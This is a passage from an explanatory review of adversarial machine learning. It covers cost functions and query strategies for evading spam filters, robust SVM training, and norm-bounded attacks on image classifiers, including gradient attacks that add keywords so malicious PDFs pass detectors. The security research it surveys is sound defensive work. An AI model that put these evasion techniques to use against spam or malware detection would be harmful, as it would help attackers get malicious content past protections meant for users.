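| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 (723) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 (49) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 (761) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 (72) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 (759) | 23,000 (755,000) |
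| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 (64) | 9,000 (78,000) |

More than half of the disguises cost at most 17% more than the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%, although the theorem allows up to 100%. The maximum entropy filter was again easier to evade.

These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not begin because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could solve this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, but they did not test it.

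The cost function counted changes to the message but not queries to the filter. By that measure, the dictionary is the best list for the spammer. Against naive Bayes, it reduced the median number of changes needed to disguise a message from 34 with the common words to 23, but it took 236,000 more queries, or about 21,000 for each word saved. Against maximum entropy, it saved two words for 109,000 more queries. Few spammers would make that trade, since an extra word costs almost nothing to send. With the dictionary, the median number of queries against each filter also exceeded the 100,000 test messages that Lowd and Meek's good-word paper considered reasonable for a mailing of 10 million.

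On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the number of queries reasonable and suggested sending them in parallel. In their paper, they more cautiously described the algorithms as generic and easy to analyse, and said that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer queries.

### Diamonds, circles and squares

Lowd and Meek's theorems covered linear classifiers and L1 costs. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to more classifiers and to a whole family of costs (the journal version appeared in 2012). Their cost function is

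A(x) = (Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where cᵢ is again the price of feature i. Setting p to 1 gives Lowd and Meek's function, setting it to 2 gives a weighted L2, and letting it grow without limit gives L∞. Besides seeing L1 as a natural edit distance for spam, Nelson and colleagues considered its weighted form especially suitable for attackers, because it charges for the amount of each change and attackers care about some features more than others.

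Their classifiers divide the input space into a malicious region, which the classifier blocks, and a region it accepts. One of the two has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, and so do detectors that accept inputs inside a sphere around normal behaviour and block the rest.

With two numerical features, each input is a point on a plane. The points at an L1 cost of 1 from the ideal attack form a diamond centred on it. Each of the diamond's four corners lies on an axis through the centre, so it differs from the ideal attack in only one feature.

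Suppose the malicious region is convex and the attacker tests the diamond's four corners. If the classifier blocks all four, it must also block the entire diamond, so no evasion costs 1 or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion that costs 1. Either way, the attacker can repeat the test with a larger or smaller diamond until the upper and lower bounds on the minimum cost are close together. A diamond in D dimensions has only 2D corners, so a search with 1,000 features and ten rounds needs at most 20,000 queries.

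Under L2 the points at a cost of 1 form a circle. Four blocked points on the axes still guarantee only the diamond between them, and an evasion could lie in the gaps between the diamond and the circle, as little as 0.71 from the centre. The gaps get worse as the number of features grows. With 100 features, 200 blocked points at a distance of 1 rule out only evasions that cost less than 0.1. More probes in other directions would help fill the gaps, but there are too many directions to cover. Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case any method needs at least

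α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1),

to find an evasion within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. With 100 features, that means about 1.3 million queries for an evasion at most twice as expensive as the cheapest one, and more than 10³⁷ for one at most 10% more expensive.

For L∞ the diamond becomes a square whose corners lie off the axes. In D dimensions it has 2ᴰ corners, which is over a million for 20 features. Nelson and colleagues proved exponential lower bounds for every p above 1, but for values other than 2 the bounds apply only when the attacker wants to get fairly close to the minimum.

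These results concern the worst case among all convex malicious regions, so they don't imply that a particular classifier is safer against an attacker who measures changes by L2 distance. A linear filter is not the worst case, because an attacker can learn its weights with Lowd and Meek's procedure and then calculate the evasion with the smallest L2 distance without further queries. Against a more complicated region, the attacker can still use the best evasion found along the axes, which evades the classifier even though its L2 distance may be up to √D times the minimum. The exponential number of queries is needed only to guarantee that no much closer evasion exists.

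When the accepted region is convex, testing the corners no longer works, because a side of the diamond can touch the region while all the corners stay outside it. Nelson and colleagues instead used a randomised search, which works for every p from 1 upwards. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which counts as efficient in the theory because it is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it is 10¹⁵ before constants and logarithms. L1 was the only cost in the family for which they had polynomial methods whichever region was convex.

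A cost function that assigns zero cost to some changes causes a different problem. An attacker can make those changes as large as necessary, and Nelson and colleagues conceded that finding a zero-cost evasion might then be intractable. They suggested assigning such features a small cost and lowering it over repeated searches, without a guarantee of success. A spammer can add words in white text on a white background at almost no cost, so a more realistic cost function could make the theory less useful.

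### From a feature vector back to an email

The diamond search also assumes that the attacker can test any point in the feature space. Against a filter that only checks whether words occur, most of those points correspond to no email, because a corner of the diamond may require a word to occur 1.6 times. *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, stated that Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two theorem was still the only known result outside the convex family. L1 had seemed a natural cost because of spam, but the new L1 guarantees did not cover the yes/no filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment.

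Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker has to turn each chosen feature vector back into an email, which they called "a generally difficult task". The attacker may also know only some of the features, or get unreliable answers to queries. Their first paper on the subject, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, includes the same caveat. But their purpose was to help analysts find weaknesses in their own filters, and analysts have access to the feature vectors.

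The open-problems paper described queries as "a second type of cost". Sending many queries takes resources and arouses suspicion, so attackers open several webmail accounts or slow down their tests, which takes more work. Nelson and colleagues wrote that applying the theory would require realistic limits on the number of queries, but did not propose a figure.

Suspicion depends on the content of the queries as well as their number. The diamond search sends variations of the message the spammer wants to deliver, which Nelson and colleagues noted makes the attacker's intentions easier to guess. They left secrecy out of their model to analyse the best possible attack.

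### Swapping one word for another

Lowd and Meek's cost function became standard. In 2014 Li and Vorobeychik wrote in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that all later work on adversarial classification had used it or a variation of it. They argued that it doesn't account for one of the easiest things a spammer can do: replace a word with another that serves the same purpose.

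"Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification" (2014) studies attackers who replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", or "claerance" for "clearance". Outside email, the Unix commands "less", "more" and "cat" all display a text file, so an attacker whose script needs one can use another.

Under a uniform linear cost, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2 if the filter has a feature for each word. Replacing "money" with "meeting" also costs 2, although it ruins the sentence. Edit distance has the same weakness, since it counts each replacement as one word substitution.

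Li and Vorobeychik gave each feature i a group Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes and changed the cost to

c(x′, x*) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ |x′ⱼ − x*ᵢ|,

where j runs over the features in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed. For "money", the formula can now compare the old value of "money" with the new value of "cash". Both are 1, so the difference is zero. The term for "cash" is also zero, because "cash" was absent before and "money" is absent now. The swap is free.

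The choice of cost function can greatly change how many word swaps a budget allows. Suppose an advertisement contains ten words that count as evidence of spam, and each has a harmless synonym among the filter's features. Each swap removes one word and adds another, so swapping all ten changes 20 features. With a budget of 5, the uniform cost function allows only two swaps, so a tester might conclude that the filter is safe. The new function assigns synonym swaps a lower cost, so all ten fit within the same budget.

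Li and Vorobeychik measured the effect using email from the Enron corpus. They used a version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm and allowed changes to letters within words. Attacks had a much lower cost under the new function, and the cost fell further as the groups of substitutes grew. Li and Vorobeychik concluded that distance-based cost functions significantly underestimate an attacker's ability to evade a filter.

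Their attacker has a separate query budget, because they reasoned that each query represents a batch of emails the spammer must actually send. If the best evasion found within that limit exceeds the cost budget, the attacker sends the original message. The main experiments used either 5 queries and a cost budget of 5, or 10 queries and a cost budget of 20. Lowd and Meek's shortest searches had taken a median of 9,000 queries. Neither paper took its numbers from observed spammers.

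A cost of zero is probably too low for many swaps, since "Claerance" looks like a mistake and some synonyms don't fit the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues had assigned a synonym a cost of 1, so the same edit could cost 0, 1 or 2 depending on the paper. Someone also has to decide which words are equivalent. In some of their experiments, Li and Vorobeychik grouped words that differed by up to two letters, a rule that, taken literally, makes "cash" equivalent to "bath".

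An inaccurate cost function may do less harm when training a filter than when evaluating one. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, report that their training methods remained effective when they had modelled the attacker incorrectly.

Substitution also affects how many words a filter should use. Developers often drop the less informative features so that a classifier doesn't learn chance patterns in its training data. But if a filter checks for "money" and ignores "cash", a spammer can replace the first with the second, which removes evidence of spam without adding any. In Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 tests, filters facing an attacker generally did best with more features than ordinary testing would suggest.

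They also tried using the groups in the filter itself, giving it one feature per group to record whether any word in that group occurs. If "money" and "cash" are in the same group, replacing one with the other leaves the feature vector unchanged. On the Enron mail, this simple method often made fewer errors under attack than two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error rate.

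## Robust training and simulated attacks, 2003 to 2013: fixing how much may change

Lowd and Meek's spammer looked for the smallest change that would get a message past a finished filter. Training a filter to withstand such attacks is harder, because the filter's weights change during training. Each time they change, the attacker's best move may change too, and the developer has to work it out again for every training message. Between 2003 and 2013 researchers made this manageable by fixing in advance how much an attacker could change, then training against the worst change within that limit.

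Most of them used support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM adds up weighted features, like the filters described so far, but its training also asks for a safety margin. If y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the penalty for one message is

loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

where w holds the weights, x the features and b the offset. This is the hinge loss. The advertisement for free pills scores 4 in the four-word filter, so its loss is 0. If an attacker lowers the score to −1, the loss is 2. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, which helps to keep the classifier from learning chance patterns.

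### Deleting up to K features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let an adversary delete up to K features from each input by setting their values to zero. They had spammers in mind, but also words that go out of use and camera pixels that stop working.

The worst set of features to delete is easy to find, even though 784 pixels and K = 50 allow more than 10⁷⁹ possible sets. Each feature contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the correct answer, so the adversary sorts the features by contribution and deletes the top K. In the advertisement, "pills" contributes 3 and "free" contributes 2, so with K = 2 the adversary deletes both words and the score falls from 4 to −1.

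Training also needs this worst case as a formula that works for any weights. Globerson and Roweis wrote the adversary's gain as

s = max Σ αⱼ y wⱼ xⱼ, subject to 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 and Σ αⱼ = K,

where αⱼ is the share of feature j that the adversary deletes. Allowing fractions doesn't change the answer, because shifting a share from a smaller contribution to a larger one never lowers the total. But α and w are multiplied together, which makes the training problem awkward to solve. Globerson and Roweis therefore replaced the maximum with an equal minimum, its linear-programming dual:

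s = min (Kz + Σ vⱼ), subject to z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼ xⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

One can think of z as an amount counted once for each deletion, and vⱼ as an extra amount added for a feature that contributes more than z. For the advertisement with K = 1, z = 2 and vⱼ = 1 for "pills" add up to 3, which is the amount that deleting "pills" takes off. The weights now appear only in linear constraints, so training becomes a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

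The method needs a surcharge variable for every feature of every training example, so 100 small images require 78,400 variables. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

They also considered an adversary who has to delete the same features from every input. This fits a broken camera better, since a dead pixel is dead in every picture, and it is less pessimistic. But they saw no efficient way to solve this version unless the possible sets of deleted features were few enough to list, so they developed and tested the version in which the adversary chooses deletions separately for each input.

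Choosing deletions separately for each message fits spam, since a spammer can edit each one differently. But the limit also lets the adversary delete words from legitimate mail, which a spammer can't do, and it leaves out added words, the easiest edit for a spammer to make.

### Fifty pixels can turn a nine into a seven

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They chose 12 pairs of digits that were hard to separate with an ordinary SVM, trained on 50 examples of each digit, and then deleted 0 to 150 pixels from each test image, in steps of 25. The robust classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the ordinary SVM's.

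The test was milder than the training because it deleted pixels at random, while the training assumed the worst possible deletions. Globerson and Roweis also chose K, the number of deletions assumed in training, separately for each pair of digits and deletion level, using held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test. For fours and sevens with 50 deleted pixels, the best K was about 25. That many worst-case deletions do about as much harm as twice as many random ones, so K isn't an estimate of what any attacker would do.

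They also looked at which 50 pixels the worst-case adversary would delete. In their examples the deletions made a five look like a three, an eight like a five and a nine like a seven. They took this as a sign that the method finds the most informative pixels and might help with choosing features. But it also means that the budget allowed changes to the correct answer. If a nine without its closing stroke looks like a seven to a person, a classifier that answers "seven" has hardly made a mistake. K counts pixels, and 50 pixels from the background have no effect on what the picture shows. (Researchers met the same problem later with pixel norms on photographs.)

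On a public set of 4,601 emails, the robust filter beat the ordinary SVM even with nothing deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it stayed ahead until about 20 words were deleted. Beyond that, both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

### Giving each feature a value

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) gave each feature j a value vⱼ and let the adversary delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. If every value is 1, N limits the number of deleted features, as K does.

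They suggested that the value could represent how informative a feature is or how much it costs to obtain, such as the price of a medical test. The second interpretation seems backwards, because a higher value makes a feature harder to delete in this model, while patients probably miss expensive tests more often than cheap ones.

In a simple test, Dekel and Shamir made 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels, and added two features that each always gave the right answer. They assigned those two a value of 10 and the rest a value of 1. When they deleted both perfect features, an ordinary SVM was wrong 47.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. Their classifier, trained with N = 20, was wrong 22% of the time, close to the best possible. It did better because they had capped the size of every weight, which forces a classifier to rely on many features.

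The values mattered a great deal on MNIST. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in a longer paper with the same title, report that with all values set to 1, even a small N let the adversary severely degrade every classifier they tried. They then set each pixel's value by how much information it gives about the digit, so deleting the most useful pixels counted the most toward N. They argued that an engineer could put more reliable sensors behind the important pixels. That could be true of a camera built for the purpose, but someone deliberately altering an image can change a central pixel as easily as one in the corner, so these values measure how useful a pixel is to the classifier rather than how hard it is to change.

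For spam, Dekel and colleagues had a better argument for linking the number of deletions to effort. If a spammer finds and disguises the words that give a message away one at a time, a filter that relies on many words stays useful for longer. The budget then represents the spammer's time, though Dekel and colleagues did not measure how long each word takes.

### Why norms are easy to analyse

Limiting the norm of a change makes those extra variables unnecessary. If an attacker changes x by δ, a linear score changes by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, and the worst case is the largest drop in the score that the limit allows.

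Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker can change every feature independently by up to ε. The attacker lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Changing feature i by ε lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so changing all of them lowers it by ε Σ |wᵢ|, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights.

Under an L1 limit, the changes to all features can total at most ε. The attacker does best by changing only one feature, as in Lowd and Meek's search with continuous features. Here, that is the feature with the largest absolute weight. The score drops by ε max |wᵢ|, which is ε times the L∞ norm of the weights.

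The general rule, for p of 1 or more, is

max |w·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε  =  ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm on the left. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses the same definition, in which the dual norm of a weight vector is the largest absolute value the weighted sum can reach when the input's norm is at most 1. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual.

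The weights in the four-word filter are 3, 2, −2.5 and −2. Suppose again that its features can take any value. The advertisement scores 4, so an attacker has to lower its score by slightly more than 4 to evade the filter.

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of the weights | Largest drop at ε = 0.5 | ε at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 9.5 | 4.75 | 0.42 |
| L2 | √23.25 = 4.82 | 2.41 | 0.83 |
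| L1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

At ε = 0.5 the attacker gets through under the L∞ limit and fails under the other two.

A norm limit simplifies training because the drop it allows depends only on the weights. The worst-case loss for any message is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q), so the developer can add the term ε‖w‖_q instead of simulating the attacker. With deletions, the drop depends on which words each message contains, so Globerson and Roweis needed separate variables for every example. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still uses the L∞ case of the rule to write down the worst change against a robust SVM, in which every feature moves by the full limit against the sign of its weight.

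The rule is simple because it ignores which inputs can exist. In the L1 row, the attacker lowers "pills" from 1 to −0.33, but no email contains a word a negative number of times. If values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker has to remove "pills" entirely and then raise "meeting" by 0.4, for a total change of 1.4. The rule gives a safe bound, since a real attacker can do no better, but it may overstate the danger. It also doesn't show whether ε corresponds to any effort or expense for the attacker.

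### Regularisation as protection against a shared budget

Some of the earliest robust SVMs dealt with uncertain data more than with attackers. *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors* (Trafalis and Alwazzi, 2003) studied how stable an SVM's solution is when the inputs may be off by a bounded amount. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis worked on interval data the same year. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) describes their model as minimising the worst-case loss when each training example can lie anywhere in a box, though Globerson and Roweis describe the regions as ellipsoids. A box is an L∞ limit with its own width rⱼ for each feature, and the largest drop in a linear score is Σ rⱼ|wⱼ|. The widths have a clear meaning when they come from known measurement errors.

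Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that ordinary regularisation already protects against a kind of adversary. Suppose the adversary can move the training examples by a combined distance of at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then minimising the worst-case total loss is the same as minimising

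c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that limits the movement. With L2, this is essentially the standard SVM.

The proof relies on an example that the classifier already gets wrong. Its loss rises by one unit for every unit the adversary takes off its margin, so using the whole budget on that example adds c‖w‖ to the total loss. Splitting the budget among several examples can't add more, because no example's loss rises faster.

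The budget here covers the entire training set. Xu and colleagues considered a separate limit of c for each of the m examples overly conservative, because it would permit a combined movement of mc. That is reasonable for random noise, since errors rarely push every example in the worst direction at once. But a limit per message fits spammers better, because they can disguise every message they send, and disguising one doesn't reduce their ability to disguise the next.

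The result also means that choosing a regulariser amounts to choosing which limit on the attacker to assume. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) pairs an L1 limit on the change with an L∞ penalty on the weights, and an L∞ limit with an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty favours concentrated weights, while the L∞ penalty favours even ones. Under an L∞ limit, a classifier with weights (3, 0, 0, 0) loses 3 points per unit of ε and one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) loses 4, so the concentrated one holds up better. Under an L1 limit they lose 3 and 1, so the even one holds up much better. Dekel and Shamir's cap on the size of every weight is an L∞ limit on the weights, so it also favours even ones.

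Xu and colleagues noted that standard regularisation "essentially assumes that the disturbance is spherical", the same in every direction. They recommended studying how the data vary before choosing a norm, for instance by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. This would measure ordinary variation in the mail, but not which changes a spammer could easily make.

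### How strong an attacker to prepare for

Zhou and colleagues made attack strength an adjustable setting in the SVM and allowed only malicious examples to change. Their "free-range" attacker can move each feature up to a fraction C_f of the way towards the lowest or highest value it normally takes. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and is currently 0.8, a C_f of 0.5 lets the attacker set it anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

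Their "restrained" attacker moves towards a target xᵗ, such as the average legitimate message, and can cover at most this fraction of the distance in each feature:

C_ξ (1 − C_δ |xᵗ − x| / (|x| + |xᵗ|)).

The attack gets stronger as C_ξ rises and weaker as C_δ rises. If C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, an attacker trying to move a value from 0.8 to 0.2 can cover 70% of the gap and reach 0.38. The formula is meant to reflect what an attack loses when it moves too far from its original form. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a thief who spends less on a stolen credit card to make the purchase look normal, and so loses the money left unspent.

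The formula works less well for spam. Its ratio is 1 for any word that is absent from the spam but present in the target. At C_δ = 1, the attacker therefore can't add such a word at all, although adding a word takes a spammer almost no effort.

To avoid favouring their own method, Zhou and colleagues tested it with a different attack, which moved each malicious test example a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. At f = 1 the malicious example is identical to the legitimate one, so no classifier could tell them apart. The table shows the share of emails classified correctly on the public set of 4,601 messages that Globerson and Roweis also used.

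| Classifier | f = 0 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.680 | 0.586 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.593 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.591 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.598 |

Preparing for a moderate attack lowered accuracy on unaltered mail by about one percentage point and raised it by twelve points at f = 0.7. On a collection of spam web pages, the same preparation lowered accuracy much more. Without an attack, the ordinary SVM classified 87.4% of pages correctly, and the free-range version with C_f = 0.5 only 68.4%. With C_f at 0.7 or 0.9, accuracy was 60.6% at every attack level, as it would be if the classifier gave every page the same label. The restrained version lost much less accuracy, scoring 85.5% without an attack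 at C_ξ = 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues advised starting from attack strengths that experts in the field suggest, then raising the setting until just before performance deteriorates. The starting point depends on the attacker, but the final value depends on how much protection the classifier can have without performing worse, so two filters facing the same spammers could end up with different settings.

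### Following the gradient within a maximum distance

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used a fixed limit to test classifiers that others had already trained. Their attack, from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, searches for the input with the lowest malicious score within a distance d_max of the original. At each step, it computes the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature, and moves the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes past d_max, the attack moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. It ends when the score stops falling.

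A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same at every point, but the gradient of a classifier with a curved decision boundary varies from point to point, so the attack can get stuck. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples.

They first tried the attack on MNIST, turning a three into a seven for a linear SVM trained on 100 images. They limited the L1 distance to 5,000 grey levels in total. Since one pixel can change by at most 255, that is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, or to change all 784 by about 6 levels each. Without mimicry, the SVM accepted an image that only faintly resembled a seven. Adding mimicry made the final image look like a mixture of a three and a seven.

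The more realistic test used PDF files, which criminals often use to deliver malware. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy because the format lets new versions be appended to a file. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attack raise keyword counts but not lower them, and limited the L1 distance, here the number of added keywords, to between 0 and 50. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones.

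Adding five to ten keywords was usually enough to evade a linear SVM. The attack kept adding the same keyword, in most cases "/Linearized", because each addition moved the classifier's score further toward benign than adding any other keyword would. This is the L1 case of the dual-norm rule, except that the attacker cannot delete keywords and so can use only those whose weights help evasion when their counts increase.

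SVMs with curved boundaries were harder to evade, and neural networks at first seemed much more robust. But the neural networks' scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction. Adding the mimicry term provided one, and the attack then succeeded far more often. The distance limit was the same in both tests, so the networks' apparent robustness was due to a weak search.

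An attacker without direct access to the detector did almost as well. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 files, labelled with the real detector's answers, and attacked the substitute instead. d_max doesn't measure the work of collecting the files and getting those answers.

### One distance, two meanings

Both tests limit the L1 distance, but a unit of it means something different in each. In the PDF test it is one more keyword, which corresponds to something an attacker can do to a file. Biggio and colleagues explain how: insert comments, add pages, or embed a harmless action that runs when the file opens. These take different amounts of work, and one addition can change several counts at once, but the limit charges 1 for every keyword. (Later studies of PDF malware checked whether the altered files still worked.)

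For digits, the limit applies to the total change in brightness. An attacker gives up nothing by changing brightness, so the limit can only serve to keep the picture recognisable, for example as a three. It does this imperfectly, because a total change of 5,000 grey levels can be spread out as a faint haze or concentrated in 20 conspicuous dots.

The PDF attack only adds content, so the malicious code stays in the file however many keywords the attacker adds. The distance limit of 50 isn't needed to preserve that code and can therefore only represent the attacker's effort. The paper gives no reason to think that the fiftieth keyword is harder to add than the fifth.

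## Images, 2013 to 2019: how pixel norms became the standard budget

From 2013, research on evasion increasingly studied photographs and neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. The choice of norm had made little difference for filters that only check whether words occur. But a pixel value in an ordinary digital picture has 256 possible levels, so a change can be small under one norm and large under another, and anyone who sets a budget has to choose a norm.

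### L2: the closest misclassified picture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know whether a network that classifies a photograph correctly also gives the right answer for pictures that look almost the same. They searched for the closest picture with a wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1,

where x is the original picture, r is the change, f gives the network's label and l is the wrong label they were aiming for. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Like Lowd and Meek's spammer, this search has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that works.

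The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and c sets the weight given to the size of the change, ‖r‖. They ran a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, with different values of c to find a misclassified picture as close as possible to the original.

For AlexNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The network labelled the altered example pictures as ostriches. On MNIST, an average change of 0.058 made a small network misclassify every training digit. Random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused that network no errors.

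These averages are root mean squares, which means the L2 length of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Without that division, the comparison would reverse, because a change of 0.0065 to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 length of 2.5, while a change of 0.058 to an MNIST digit has an L2 length of 1.6.

Szegedy and colleagues gave no separate argument for L2, though it suits the calculation. The squared length varies smoothly with every pixel, so a gradient-based optimiser can reduce it gradually. They were studying how neural networks behave and did not consider an attacker's expenses.

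### L∞: pixel precision and the sign step

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason for using a norm. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, so they lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. The paper argued that a classifier should therefore give the same answer if every pixel changes by less than that. An L∞ limit expresses this condition exactly, because it caps each pixel's change separately.

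"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used L∞ to explain why such small changes to an image can change a classifier's score so much. If a linear classifier has n weights with an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn. With an average weight size of 0.1, an L∞ change of 1/255 moves the score by 0.3 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and by 59 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 inputs.

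Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so that gᵢ shows how fast the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. As with a linear filter, the worst change under an L∞ limit moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

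x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation, and for a linear classifier it finds the worst change exactly, as the dual-norm rule implies. On a linear classifier that separated threes from sevens, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Under an L2 limit, the best small step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε, so that δ = εg/‖g‖₂. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is (2, −1, 2), which has length 3. With an L∞ limit of 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). With an L2 limit of 0.15, it is (0.1, −0.05, 0.1). The second pixel changes half as much as the others because its gradient is half as large in magnitude.

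The precision argument justifies a limit of about 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues kept close to this in their best-known example, where ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest 8-bit step on the scale their network used. For MNIST they set ε to 0.25, which is 64 grey levels, and a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. They justified this much larger limit differently, arguing in a footnote that MNIST pixels mostly represent either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can still read the digits easily.

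*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the equal limit on every pixel as a way "to control the cost of attacking". This is a cost only in a formal sense, because someone who can edit an image file can change a pixel by 64 levels as easily as by one.

### L0: changing as few pixels as possible

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues limited the number of pixels changed. Their general formula allows any norm "appropriate" to the inputs, but their algorithm keeps the number of altered features low. They presented this as an advantage because it disturbs less of the input.

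A gradient-based optimiser can't minimise L0 directly. L0 counts a changed pixel as 1 whether it changes by one level or by 255, so making the change slightly smaller doesn't lower the count. Papernot and colleagues therefore picked pixels greedily. They calculated how each pixel affects each of the network's outputs and combined these effects into a saliency map, which gives each pixel a score. They then changed the pixels with the best scores and repeated the process until the network gave the label they wanted or the number of changed pixels reached a limit.

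*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a version that picks two pixels at a time. For each pair, α is the total effect on the output for the target label, and β is the total effect on all the other outputs. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, the algorithm picks the one with the largest value of −αβ. A pair with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6, so it beats a pair with α = 5 and β = −1, which scores 5 despite its larger effect on the target label.

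On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues got the classifier to assign the label they chose 97.1% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Each altered digit took less than a second to compute. The digits had conspicuous specks, but people could still read them.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for L∞ was that many tiny changes add up to cause misclassification. Other researchers later fooled networks by changing one or a few pixels, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that this explanation is unnecessary.

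### Three norms, because earlier papers had used them

Carlini and Wagner built a separate attack for each of three norms, L0, L2 and L∞. They chose these norms because most existing papers had used one of them, and because the defence they wanted to test had claimed security under L0 and L∞. They wrote that no distance perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to people, and they passed "no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal".

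That defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. It had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every picture they tried.

Their attacks minimise

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ),

where f falls to zero or below once the network gives the target label. This resembles Szegedy and colleagues' method, but Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the best gave changes about three times smaller than the worst. The worst was the loss that most earlier papers had recommended. They calculated f from the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, and chose c by repeatedly narrowing its range. For L0 they worked by elimination, running the L2 attack, ruling out pixels that had little effect on the result, and running it again on the rest.

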